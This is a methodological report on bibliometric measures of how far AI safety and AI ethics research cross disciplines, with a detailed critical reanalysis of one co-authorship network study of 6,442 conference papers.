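# Bibliometric evidence on how far AI safety research crosses disciplines

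## What the studies measure and how

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications through their authors, references, venues and text. Researchers have begun to apply it to work on the risks and social effects of artificial intelligence to find out how far that work crosses disciplines. They ask whether the people who try to make AI systems safe write papers with the people who study what those systems do to workers, courts or markets, whether the two groups read each other's work, and whether they study the same problems. Each question needs a different measure, and a field can score high on one and low on another.

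### Four literatures

Technical alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the research on keeping AI systems reliable, controllable and free of catastrophic failure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw a future superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast this worry as five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the task, and the problem of supervising work too large or too hard for people to check.

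AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. The rest goes mainly to large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that also spreads its ideas through online forums, career programmes and policy advocacy, which conference databases don't cover. Researchers counting AI safety papers must therefore decide which ones qualify, and their definitions differ. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, so it would exclude a paper on the politics of an AI pause.

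AI ethics research is easier to find. It covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, and centres on two conferences that began in 2018: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) lists both conferences among the most frequent outlets for papers on ethical issues, along with the journals *AI and Ethics* and *AI & Society*.

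AI governance research, which studies the laws, institutions and policies that shape how AI is built and used, has no central venue. Researchers publish in law reviews, policy journals and think-tank reports, and some also publish at the ethics conferences. Roytburg and Miller included regulatory terms in their list of ethics keywords, so papers on AI regulation tend to be counted as ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort papers by venue or laboratory, which puts governance work on both sides of their comparison. Neither design can show how governance relates to the other fields.

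The economics of AI covers the effects of AI on productivity, wages, growth and competition, and economists publish it mostly in their own journals and working-paper series. It differs from the use of AI in economics. For example, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, mention a review by Bickley, Chan and Torgler of machine learning for economic and financial forecasting. An economist who cites a neural network paper for that purpose is citing across disciplines but not addressing how AI affects the economy.

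### Why integration is in question

Part of the interest in these studies comes from an unresolved dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, which Roytburg and Miller describe from both sides. Critics of AI safety argue that its concern with improbable catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from harms people already suffer. Critics of AI ethics reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Alignment's academic standing is also a factor. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", though the subject is now gaining ground in computer science departments.

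Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two groups pursue parallel agendas, one may rediscover concepts and tools that the other already has, and problems that lie between them may go unstudied. They do not conclude that the groups should merge. Separate communities can follow separate lines of inquiry, and a forced synthesis might dilute both. The historian of science Peter Galison goes further in *Trading Zone*, where he draws on physics to argue that science owes its strength and stability to its disunity. A low score on a measure of integration is therefore a description, and whether low integration is harmful has to be argued separately.

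### Four things integration can mean

Two fields might count as integrated if their members work together, cite one another, or study the same problem, or if people in one field change a method or a conclusion because of the other. These can occur in any combination. For example, an ethicist can co-author a paper while the engineers run the experiment they had already planned, and two groups can study the same failure of the same system without knowing about each other.

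Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw a related distinction between bridging communities, worldviews and problems. They examine only problems because, they argue, studying communities and worldviews requires sociological or anthropological fieldwork.

Most advocates of integration probably hope it will change research methods, but such changes are the hardest to see in publication data. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013) report a clear case in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*. Erik Fisher, a humanist, joined an engineering laboratory and asked its researchers how they made decisions. His questions led one of them to replace a key compound in a synthesis with a related one that nobody there had thought to try, and the new process was cleaner and gave a higher yield. A paper on that synthesis need not list Fisher as an author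 or cite him, and its vocabulary would come entirely from chemistry.

Two ideas from the study of science help describe how separate fields work together. In a trading zone, groups with different methods and aims cooperate without merging. Galison's *Trading with the Enemy* gives the example of two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette. They must agree that the objects are exchangeable, but one may regard the statuette as sacred and the other as decoration. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to contribute to it. The sociologist Harry Collins acquired it during years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a written test that Gorman and colleagues describe, the judges picked Collins as the physicist slightly more often than they picked the real physicist.

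Both ideas have been used loosely. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, object to writers who invoke a trading zone to settle worries about communication between cultures without examining how the exchange works. Their objection applies to *What holds AI safety together?*, in which social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship and concluded that AI safety resembles a trading zone. The traders in that study are universities, companies and non-profits, which exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy. These are sectors rather than disciplines, so a computer scientist at a company who writes with one at a university crosses no disciplinary boundary. Interactional expertise is harder still to find in a database, because someone who has it may referee a paper or ask the decisive question in a seminar without appearing in any author list.

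### Three kinds of trace

A shared author list records that several people agreed to put their names to one piece of work. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because it shows collaboration most directly. *What holds AI safety together?* also uses co-authorship, noting that the "valence" of a citation, whether it signals approval or something else, is much more ambiguous than a public acknowledgement of joint work. But author lists are ambiguous too. A listed author may have contributed months of shared work, supervision, or access to a dataset, and many pairs of authors on a forty-author paper may never have spoken. Roytburg and Miller also concede that co-authorship misses cases where someone reads a paper from another field and uses it.

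Citations capture some of that influence. A citation shows only that an author chose to list a work, so a count does not separate a method the author adopted from a work mentioned in passing. In *We are Who We Cite*, a study of natural language processing, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) treat how much one field cites another as a rough indicator of influence. They acknowledge that some references matter far more to a paper than others, and they rely on large totals and trends. Unlike co-authorship, citations have a direction. For example, economists may cite computer scientists often without being cited in return.

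Writers in different fields can use similar words without any contact between them. Text is therefore the best of the three measures for finding common problems, but the weakest evidence of a relationship. The same word can also have several meanings. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* examines the different meanings of "bias" in the field, and "alignment" may refer to a formal property of a system or to the question of whose values it should serve. Conversely, a simple word count would separate ethicists' work on transparency from safety researchers' work on interpretability, although Roytburg and Miller note that both deal with systems whose workings nobody can see.

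### Measuring links between authors

A co-authorship network is a graph in which each author is a point and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. A paper with *n* authors produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so a paper with two authors produces one link and a paper with ten produces 45. To keep large teams from dominating the graph, *What holds AI safety together?* gives each link a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1). Each of the ten-author paper's links then has a weight of 1/3, for a total of 15, compared with 1 for the two-author paper.

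The simplest measure of separation is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group:

h = (links within groups) / (all links)

Roytburg and Miller also compute a weighted version, in which a pair who have written several papers together counts for more.

A second approach asks how far apart people are. The shortest path between two authors is the smallest number of links that leads from one to the other: two co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author but have never written together are two steps apart. In the weighted form the length of a link is one divided by its weight, so that a pair with four joint papers lie a quarter of a step apart. Roytburg and Miller compare safety (S) with ethics (E) by taking the average distance *d* across the groups and subtracting the average distance inside them:

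Δ = d(S,E) − ½ [d(S,S) + d(E,E)]

A positive value means that a typical safety researcher is farther from an ethicist than people are from colleagues in their own group. The averages cover only pairs connected by some path, so a badly divided field can look compact because pairs in separate pieces of the network are left out. It therefore helps to know also what share of all pairs can reach each other within, say, five steps.

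Betweenness identifies the people on whom such paths depend. For an author *v* it is

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between authors *s* and *t*, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that run through *v*, and the sum covers all pairs of other authors. If three equally short paths connect two people and one of them passes through *v*, that pair adds a third to *v*'s score. A bridge author is someone through whom many of the shortest paths between two groups run. Roytburg and Miller's "bridge concentration" is the fraction of paths between safety and ethics that pass through a small set of top-ranked authors. These are possible routes on a map of past papers. Whether any idea ever travelled along them is another matter.

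### What chance alone produces

Homophily is easy to misread because unequal group sizes raise it even when authors have no preference for their own group. If 80% of authors belong to one group and 20% to the other, and everyone finds co-authors at random, a link joins two members of the large group with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and two members of the small group with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So 68% of links fall within a group. The figure would be 50% with two equal groups and 90.5% with a split of 95 to 5. A homophily of 80% would therefore indicate strong separation between equal groups, but more mixing than chance with a 95 to 5 split.

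The remedy is a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows what value a measure would take by chance. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, builds the correction into a single number, the assortativity coefficient. For a network whose links have no direction it is

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢ²) / (1 − Σ aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of links that join two members of group *i*, and aᵢ is the fraction of all link ends that belong to group *i*. The coefficient is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when no link crosses between groups. In the 80/20 example, if 84% of links were within groups, *r* would be (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

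Here "homophily" means the raw share, as Roytburg and Miller use it, and "assortativity" means the corrected coefficient. Other papers don't always make this distinction. Newman's review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, uses "homophily" and "assortative mixing" for the same tendency, and *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) uses the coefficient *r* to measure homophily by department, affiliation, position or country.

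Newman's formula uses link ends because some groups collaborate more than others. If the 20% minority collaborates heavily and holds 40% of the link ends, random mixing gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, well below 68%. The two null models that Roytburg and Miller use differ in whether they account for this. A label shuffle keeps the network fixed and reassigns the group labels at random, which yields about 68% in this example. A degree-preserving rewire keeps each author's label and number of links but reconnects the links at random, which yields about 52%. An observed homophily of 68% would therefore look like chance under the label shuffle but like a marked preference under the rewire. Readers need the null model's value as well as the *p*-value, because in a network with thousands of links even a trivial excess over chance can be statistically significant.

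A single figure for the whole network can also conceal differences between groups. In the earlier case where both groups hold link ends in proportion to their size, an overall homophily of 80% means that members of the large group have 87.5% of their links with one another, against 80% expected by chance. For the small group, the figures are 50% and 20%. The small group therefore has a much stronger tendency to link within itself, despite its lower percentage. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) illustrates the general point with five artificial networks whose local mixing patterns are quite different, although each has 40 points, 160 links and an overall assortativity of exactly zero.

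Citations need a baseline as much as co-authorship does, since a large field will attract many citations merely by being large. Li and colleagues divide the observed number of citations from field *i* to field *j* by an expected number:

Rᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ / Eᵢⱼ, with Eᵢⱼ = (Nᵢ/N) × (Nⱼ/N) × C

Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two fields, N is the number of papers in all fields, and C is the total number of citations. A ratio above 1 means more citations than expected from the sizes of the fields. Li and colleagues describe a random matching that preserves how many citations each field sends and receives, but their formula uses numbers of papers instead. A field with long reference lists will therefore tend to score above 1 with every other field.

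### Measuring the spread of disciplines

Field diversity describes how widely a paper's references, or a team's authors, are spread over disciplines. Let *pₖ* be the share that belongs to discipline *k*. Li and colleagues use Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Wahle and colleagues subtract the sum of squared shares from one:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Both equal zero when every reference goes to one discipline and rise as the references spread out. *D* is the probability that two references, drawn at random with replacement, come from different disciplines. For a paper with 16 references to computer science and 4 to economics, *D* is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The 0.68 is the same sum as in the example of random co-authors.

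Spreading a few citations across several fields raises the entropy much more than it raises *D*. If the four outside references go to economics, law, philosophy and sociology, one each, *D* rises from 0.32 to 0.35, while the entropy (with natural logarithms) rises from 0.50 to 0.78. Wahle and colleagues give the range of their index as 0 to 1, but with their 23 fields its maximum is 22/23, or about 0.96, by this report's calculation. The maximum entropy for 23 fields is about 3.14. Neither formula accounts for how different the disciplines are from one another, but an index called Rao-Stirling diversity does.

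The result also depends on whether the analyst computes diversity for each paper or for a whole field at once. If half the papers in a field cite only computer science and the other half cite only economics, the pooled references have a *D* of 0.5, but each paper has a *D* of zero. Li and colleagues work paper by paper, whereas Wahle and colleagues pool all of a field's citations for their headline figures. A high pooled figure can come from two groups that share a conference but never read each other's literature.

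### Measuring similarity of text

To compare what papers are about, researchers use a language model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while (1, 0) and (0, 1), which point in unrelated directions, have a cosine of 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh embed papers with a model called SentenceBERT. For each year, they average the cosine over pairs of one safety paper and one ethics paper. They also use a topic model, an algorithm that groups documents by the similarity of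 their words. Their topic model, BERTopic, forms the groups from embeddings.

Chance also affects text similarity. Any two machine learning abstracts in academic English will resemble each other somewhat, whatever their specific topics, so an average cosine of, say, 0.3 between two fields means little without the average within each field. Averages also hide how similarity is distributed, since a few shared problems on which the texts nearly coincide can give the same mean as a faint resemblance everywhere. The measure captures closeness of subject, so two teams that write about auditing language models will usually score high even if they have never heard of each other, as will a paper and its rebuttal.

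## Shared authors between AI safety and AI ethics: 6,442 conference papers

Roytburg and Miller apply most of the network measures described above to a single collection of papers. They posted the study in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They describe "a deeply insular structure" in which more than four in five collaborations stay within one field and the links between the fields depend on a few people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how conference papers treat racial harm, already cites this result as evidence of the separation between authors, and examines the content of the papers instead. Roytburg and Miller's tables support a milder conclusion. Authors do specialise in safety or ethics, but probably less sharply than the headline figure suggests,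 and there is little sign that the links between the fields are unusually fragile.

### Building the corpus

The collection began with all 102,329 papers that twelve conference venues published from 2020 to 2025, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. Four venues cover machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the AAAI conference). Five cover natural language processing and supplied about half of the papers. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

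The collection lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which had not yet reached the databases, so the network leaves out much of the year in which safety research grew most. Silva and Oduro, using a narrower definition of safety, counted 2,182 safety papers in the main tracks of ten conferences over the same six years, 1,282 of them from 2025.

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not passed peer review and many also appear as conference papers. Researchers would also have to find preprints by following links from author to author, so the sampling method would itself influence the structure of the network found. This last reason is a good one, but the exclusion means that alignment researchers who publish mainly as preprints or on forums appear only through their occasional conference papers, if at all.

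Roytburg and Miller then narrowed the collection with two filters. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field and kept the roughly 11,800 papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each remaining paper's title and abstract whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A third of these papers come from the natural language processing venues and a fifth from FAccT and AIES.

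The second filter was necessary because the keyword lists let in too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the lists found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model did better. Two annotators checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. Most of the papers in the corpus therefore probably belong there, although the keywords will have missed some ethics papers.

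Deciding which side a paper falls on is a separate step, and for this Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords. Each paper's score is

s = (safety matches) / (safety matches + ethics matches)

Papers that score 1 count as "pure" safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. By this rule, 2,874 papers (44.6%) are pure safety, 2,959 (45.9%) are pure ethics and 609 (9.5%) are mixed. The language model had also been instructed to name each paper's field, so a label based on the main topic was already available. Keyword scores, by contrast, depend on incidental words. For example, "testing" and "validation" are both on the safety list, so a fairness paper whose abstract mentions validation could count as mixed. Random errors of this kind would make the two fields look less separate than they are.

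### Where the keywords put governance, economics and interpretability

An appendix to the preprint prints the keyword lists but shows only about 80 terms for each side. The ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "AI regulation". They also include "job automation", "economic displacement" and "labor rights", so an economist who writes about displaced workers counts as an ethics researcher. The safety list has some political terms too, such as "AI arms race" and "race to the bottom". The data have no separate category for economics or governance.

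These conferences also would not be a good place to look for either field. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 accepted papers, of which 183 are ethics papers mainly about governance and law, and 28 are safety papers about technical governance and policy. Another 58 concern labour and data work.

How interpretability is classified affects far more papers. Roytburg and Miller count "interpretability" and "explainability" as safety keywords, along with "out-of-distribution", a term for data unlike a model's training data. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword, but "AI transparency" is a safety keyword, so an abstract with the longer phrase could match both lists. Silva and Oduro define safety more narrowly and put robustness and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a separate class. They report that their labels agree closely with Roytburg and Miller's on ethics, but that their safety class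 is narrower. Even under Silva and Oduro's definition, interpretability makes up 35% of safety papers.

A computer scientist who explains the decisions of a credit-scoring model may therefore appear on the safety side of the network without having considered superintelligence. The dispute between people who fear catastrophe and people who study present harms motivated the study, but the study's labels instead separate a broad technical literature on reliability, robustness and explanation from a broad literature on fairness, privacy and social effects.

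### Why co-authorship, and whose

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of whether anyone took up an idea, and think the direction of citations complicates a study of separation. They add that AI research is collaborative enough to give a dense network, and point to a ratio of 3.2 authors per paper. However, that ratio is the number of different names divided by the number of papers, and it is high partly because 78% of the authors appear only once.

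Roytburg and Miller exclude these one-time authors from the author network. They say that including them would leave the network too sparse to analyse and make homophily depend on how many such authors each field had. Though they do not mention it, the exclusion also removes automatic matches. Co-authors whose only paper is the one they wrote together all take that paper's label, so they always match. The network keeps 4,564 authors, or 22% of the total.

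### The homophily figure

In this network, homophily (the share of links that stay within one field) is 83.1%. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety, and for ethics the share is 68.2%. The overall share is higher than both because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups but only once in the total.

Let SS, EE and SE stand for the numbers of safety–safety, ethics–ethics and safety–ethics links. If no other kind of link exists, then

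SS / (SS + SE) = 0.735, so SS = 2.77 × SE

EE / (EE + SE) = 0.682, so EE = 2.14 × SE

h = (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

The result matches the published figure exactly. Roytburg and Miller give ten sets of homophily figures, for two networks before and after they removed prominent members. The same arithmetic reproduces the overall value in all ten sets, to within rounding. Every link in their calculation must therefore have joined two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each.

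The paper gives *p*-values for homophily but not the average of the null models, so how much of the 83.1% would arise by chance has to be estimated from the published percentages. Safety accounts for 55.3% of link ends and ethics for 44.7%, so under random mixing the expected share of links within a group would be 0.553² + 0.447² = 0.506. Newman's assortativity coefficient is then (0.831 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506), or about 0.66. This would be a strong separation if the labels were reliable.

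### Half of the authors are mixed

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, Roytburg and Miller class 1,233 as pure safety, 1,003 as pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, as mixed, meaning they have used both vocabularies. This overlap does not look much like a schism, but authors still specialise more than they would by chance. If each author's papers were drawn at random from the corpus, 59% of authors with two papers would be mixed, according to a calculation from the published shares, and the percentage would be higher for authors with more papers.

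The mixed authors also make the 83.1% hard to interpret. A pure safety author has only papers that score 1, and a pure ethics author has only papers that score 0. A paper they wrote together would need both scores, so the study's rules make a link between them impossible. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100% by definition, and every link between safety and ethics, about 17% of the total, must have a mixed author on at least one end.

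Roytburg and Miller's claim that over four in five collaborations occur between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" cannot be right. If they had kept mixed authors as a third category and counted only links between two pure authors as internal, the overall figure could be no higher than 73.5%, the larger of the two group figures. To get 83.1%, they must have assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, presumably by whether the author's score was above or below one half. The paper does not state the rule, but the accompanying code and filtered data should show it.

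The difference is large in practice. If the rule is the one just guessed, a researcher with four papers on jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and two on hate speech counts as a safety author. Every paper they write with another safety-leaning author, including any on hate speech, then adds to the separation between the fields.

### Labels taken from shared papers

Another problem is that linked authors would tend to have matching labels even if every author leaned clearly toward one field and nobody preferred partners from their own field. An author's label comes from that author's papers, and two linked authors share at least one paper, which counts toward the same label for both.

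A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Every author has three papers and takes the label of the majority, and two authors share exactly one paper. If the shared paper is about safety, an author ends up on the safety side unless both of that author's other papers are about ethics, which happens a quarter of the time. Each author thus matches the shared paper with probability 3/4, and the two authors match each other with probability

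(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 10/16 = 62.5%

Homophily is well above 50% in this example, even though nobody has any preference. It rises to 75% if the two authors share two of their three papers, and to 100% if they share all three. Regular collaborators will therefore look like members of the same camp whatever they work on.

When two coauthors each have only two papers, one of them shared, a majority can't decide their labels. Suppose instead that papers lean toward safety or ethics with varying strength, and that each author takes the label of their paper with the stronger lean. One time in three, the shared paper has the strongest lean of the three, so both authors take its label. Otherwise their labels match half the time. Overall, they match 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67%, of the time.

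The real effect depends on how many papers each author has and how many each pair shares, and neither number is in the paper. The excess in the observed network would be about 21 percentage points with a baseline of 62.5%, compared with 32 or 33 with a baseline of 51%. So some separation probably remains after a correction, but its size is unknown.

Neither of the study's null models removes this effect. Shuffling the authors' labels breaks the link between each label and the papers it was based on, and rewiring gives authors new partners they have never written with. Both models put the chance level near 50%, so any homophily the scoring itself produces is counted as the authors' preference.

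A suitable null model would keep each paper's authors fixed and shuffle the scores among papers, preferably within the same year and conference. One would then recompute every author's label, measure homophily again, and repeat this a thousand times. Any homophily in the real network above the average of those runs would not come from the scoring. Part of it would still reflect specialisation, since someone who writes only about interpretability will match colleagues who do the same. To isolate the choice of co-authors, one could label both people in each pair using only papers they did not write together. Roytburg and Miller report neither calculation.

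Studies of other networks give further reason to keep the papers in the model. Large teams alone can make a collaboration network look tightly knit, even if nobody seeks out the colleagues of colleagues. *Configuration Models of Random Hypergraphs* (2019) uses null models that keep each group whole instead of breaking it into pairs, and finds that collaboration networks are about as clustered as these models predict. *Transitivity and degree assortativity explained* (2019) examines networks that include co-authorship in biology and mathematics. When people were linked directly, well-connected people tended to link to each other, but in the underlying graph, which links people to their papers or boards, the corresponding coefficient was negative.

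### Papers linked by a common author

Roytburg and Miller built a second network, in which each point is a paper and a link joins two papers that share an author. Homophily in this network is 71.2% overall, 46.5% for safety papers and 61.6% for ethics papers. They consider this result less pronounced than the first. They attribute this to a few bridge authors who write one paper with safety specialists and another with ethics specialists, which makes the literature look more integrated than the people who produce it.

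The paper network is arguably the better measure. It avoids the circularity because a paper's label comes from its own text and its links come from its author list. Roytburg and Miller must still have assigned the mixed papers to a side, but these make up less than a tenth of the corpus, whereas half of the authors in the other network are mixed.

The published percentages imply that chance mixing in this network would give a homophily of about 52%, and that the assortativity coefficient is about 0.40 instead of 0.66. About 29% of the links join a safety paper to an ethics paper, roughly three-fifths of the 48% expected if researchers moved between the two subjects at random. This is the study's firmest evidence of separation, and it shows that researchers have a marked tendency to specialise.

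Author labels average out a person's work, which may explain the lower figure more than a few exceptional bridge authors do. For example, if someone has three safety papers and one ethics paper, the four papers have six links among them, and three of these cross between the fields. In the author network, the same person may be labeled only as a safety author. If their co-authors on the ethics paper also lean toward safety, that network contains no crossing link, even though safety researchers wrote a paper on ethics.

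In the paper network, an author with 20 papers produces 190 links, so the most prolific people have a disproportionate effect on the total. The network also measures how often one person works on both subjects, rather than how often specialists in each work together.

### Distances between the two fields

Roytburg and Miller next ask how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps along the author network. The preprint gives these shares:

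| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They compare the last column, safety–ethics pairs, with the average of the other two. At five steps that average is 19.3%, and the safety–ethics figure is 2.4 points lower. The gap is 1.4 points at three steps and 1.0 point at seven, where it is no longer statistically significant.

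The average hides a difference between the two groups. At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety researcher (16.9%) than another ethics researcher (15.0%), and the same is true at seven. Two communities isolated from each other would not produce this pattern. It is consistent with a fairly compact safety group and a looser ethics group, and many of the routes between ethics researchers may run through safety researchers. Safety–ethics pairs are the least likely to connect only at three steps. Part of that deficit may again come from the labels, because direct co-authors tend to share one.

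Roytburg and Miller also compare the 16.9% with 21.5%, the value they expect in a network with random labels. The 21.5% is hard to reconcile with the table. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the network, so the share of all pairs within five steps stays the same, and safety–ethics pairs should on average show that share. It must be an average of the table's three columns, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. That average is 18% or 19% if safety accounts for between 50% and 60% of all authors, and safety would have to account for about 83% for it to reach 21.5%.

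The gap may partly reflect productivity, because the observed figures cover only pure authors while the shuffle also gives labels to mixed ones. Mixed authors probably have more papers on average, and so more co-authors, which would bring them closer to other authors. Against a baseline of 18% or 19%, safety–ethics pairs fall short by one or two points instead of nearly five.

Weighted distances, which treat frequent co-authors as closer, give a similar result. Four-fifths of the connected safety–safety pairs are within a distance of 6.0, but including the same fraction of safety–ethics pairs requires a longer distance. Roytburg and Miller do not state how much longer, and they describe the mean distances as "superficially similar".

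### Do a few people hold the fields together?

After the 83.1% figure, the claim most likely to be quoted is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. It appears in the abstracts of both the preprint and the published version, but the table behind it counts authors rather than papers. The table gives the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics that run through the 1% or 5% of authors with the most co-authors, first in the full network and then with the best-connected people removed. In each cell below, the first figure is the observed share, the second comes from shuffled labels and the third from rewired links.

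| Authors removed | Top 1% of authors | Top 5% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 / 52.9 / 38.3% | 88.1 / 86.4 / 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2 / 14.1 / 3.6% | 84.9 / 82.5 / 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 81.8 / 77.5 / 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 64.3 / 59.8 / 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 50.8 / 47.5 / 18.3% |

In the full network, the top 5% of authors, about 228 people, carry 88.1% of the paths. When the labels are shuffled, dividing the same people into two arbitrary groups, the top 5% carry 86.4%. Connections between safety and ethics therefore depend on hubs only slightly more than connections between random groups of these authors would. The difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant but too small to support a claim about how the two fields communicate. The gap from the rewired network is larger, at 11 points, and shows that AI researchers in general rely on hubs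 more than expected from their numbers of co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller infer fragility from the removals. They write that the paths the top 1% controlled "vanish entirely" after 100 authors are removed, but the same happens in both null models. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so the paths probably vanish because the removals had deleted the whole group, which would produce a zero in any network. This does not explain the 13.2% that remains after 50 removals, and the paper does not make clear whether the ranking changed as authors were removed.

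They also state that connectivity falls far faster than in the null models. For the top 5%, it falls more slowly than in either one. The observed share drops by 37 points over 200 removals, compared with 39 for shuffled labels and 59 for rewired links. For the top 1%, the observed share falls somewhat faster over the first 50 removals, by 45 points compared with 39 and 35, but it also starts higher.

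Even a steep fall would be ambiguous, because the surviving paths may have shifted from the top authors to other people, as they would in a resilient network. Demonstrating fragility would require counting how many safety–ethics pairs can still reach each other after each removal, but the published tables give reachability only for the intact network.

The effect of the removals on homophily is more informative. In the author network, homophily rises from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals, 89.7% after 200 and 90.7% after 400, so the share of crossing links falls from 17% to 9%. Well-connected authors therefore account for more than their share of the links between the fields. Some of this results from how authors are labelled, because a crossing link needs a mixed author and people with many papers have more chances to become mixed. In the paper network, overall homophily rises only from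 71.2% to 74.7%. It rises from 46.5% to 62.0% among safety papers but falls from 61.6% to 56.7% among ethics papers. The rise among safety papers fits Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that the contact safety research has with other work is concentrated in a small number of highly connected papers.

### Limits and proposals

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their corpus leaves out journals, technical reports, influential preprints and the pre-2020 work that shaped both fields. They accept that dividing safety from ethics differently could change the numbers, and that authors with a single relevant paper may behave differently from the rest. They present their results as a measure of social and institutional separation. They do not mention the shared papers behind the labels or the treatment of mixed authors.

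Their conclusion that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual" also depends on the claim that safety and ethics already share many themes. They argue for this from the literature, for instance by pairing the ethicists' concern for accountability with the safety researchers' work on supervising systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh test for such an overlap using the texts of 3,550 papers. Co-authorship data cannot distinguish an institutional barrier from a lack of interest in the other field's problems.

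They propose shared benchmarks, such as a test in which a model must resist jailbreaking while treating demographic groups equally. Such a benchmark could be useful however separate the fields are, since a safeguard that blocks more harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones from some groups more often than from others. They also recommend combining methods, so that ethicists' audits could use safety researchers' techniques for inspecting the inside of a model, and participatory design could help establish which human values a supervised system should follow.

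Roytburg and Miller also want IASEAI and other venues to set up joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They do not record any author's discipline, though, so their network cannot show how rare such partnerships are. Silva and Oduro found that 68.5% of the ethics papers at a similar set of conferences rely on automated metrics and only 10.5% on studies of people, which suggests that many of their authors are technical researchers too. A link between safety and ethics may therefore join two computer scientists, while the homophily measure would count a link within ethics between a computer scientist and a lawyer as evidence of insularity.

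## Maps of the alignment literature from a reading-list canon, forum posts and citation clusters

Roytburg and Miller built their network from conference papers and left out the preprints and forum posts where much alignment research first appears. Other researchers have mapped some of that missing material. Their maps describe how AI safety is organised, but hardly any record authors' disciplines, so readers have to infer how much contact there is between disciplines.

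### A hand-picked canon

The doctoral students who compared AI safety to a trading zone are social scientists at Columbia University. They posted their co-authorship map on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to check the list of papers it was based on. The list has 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

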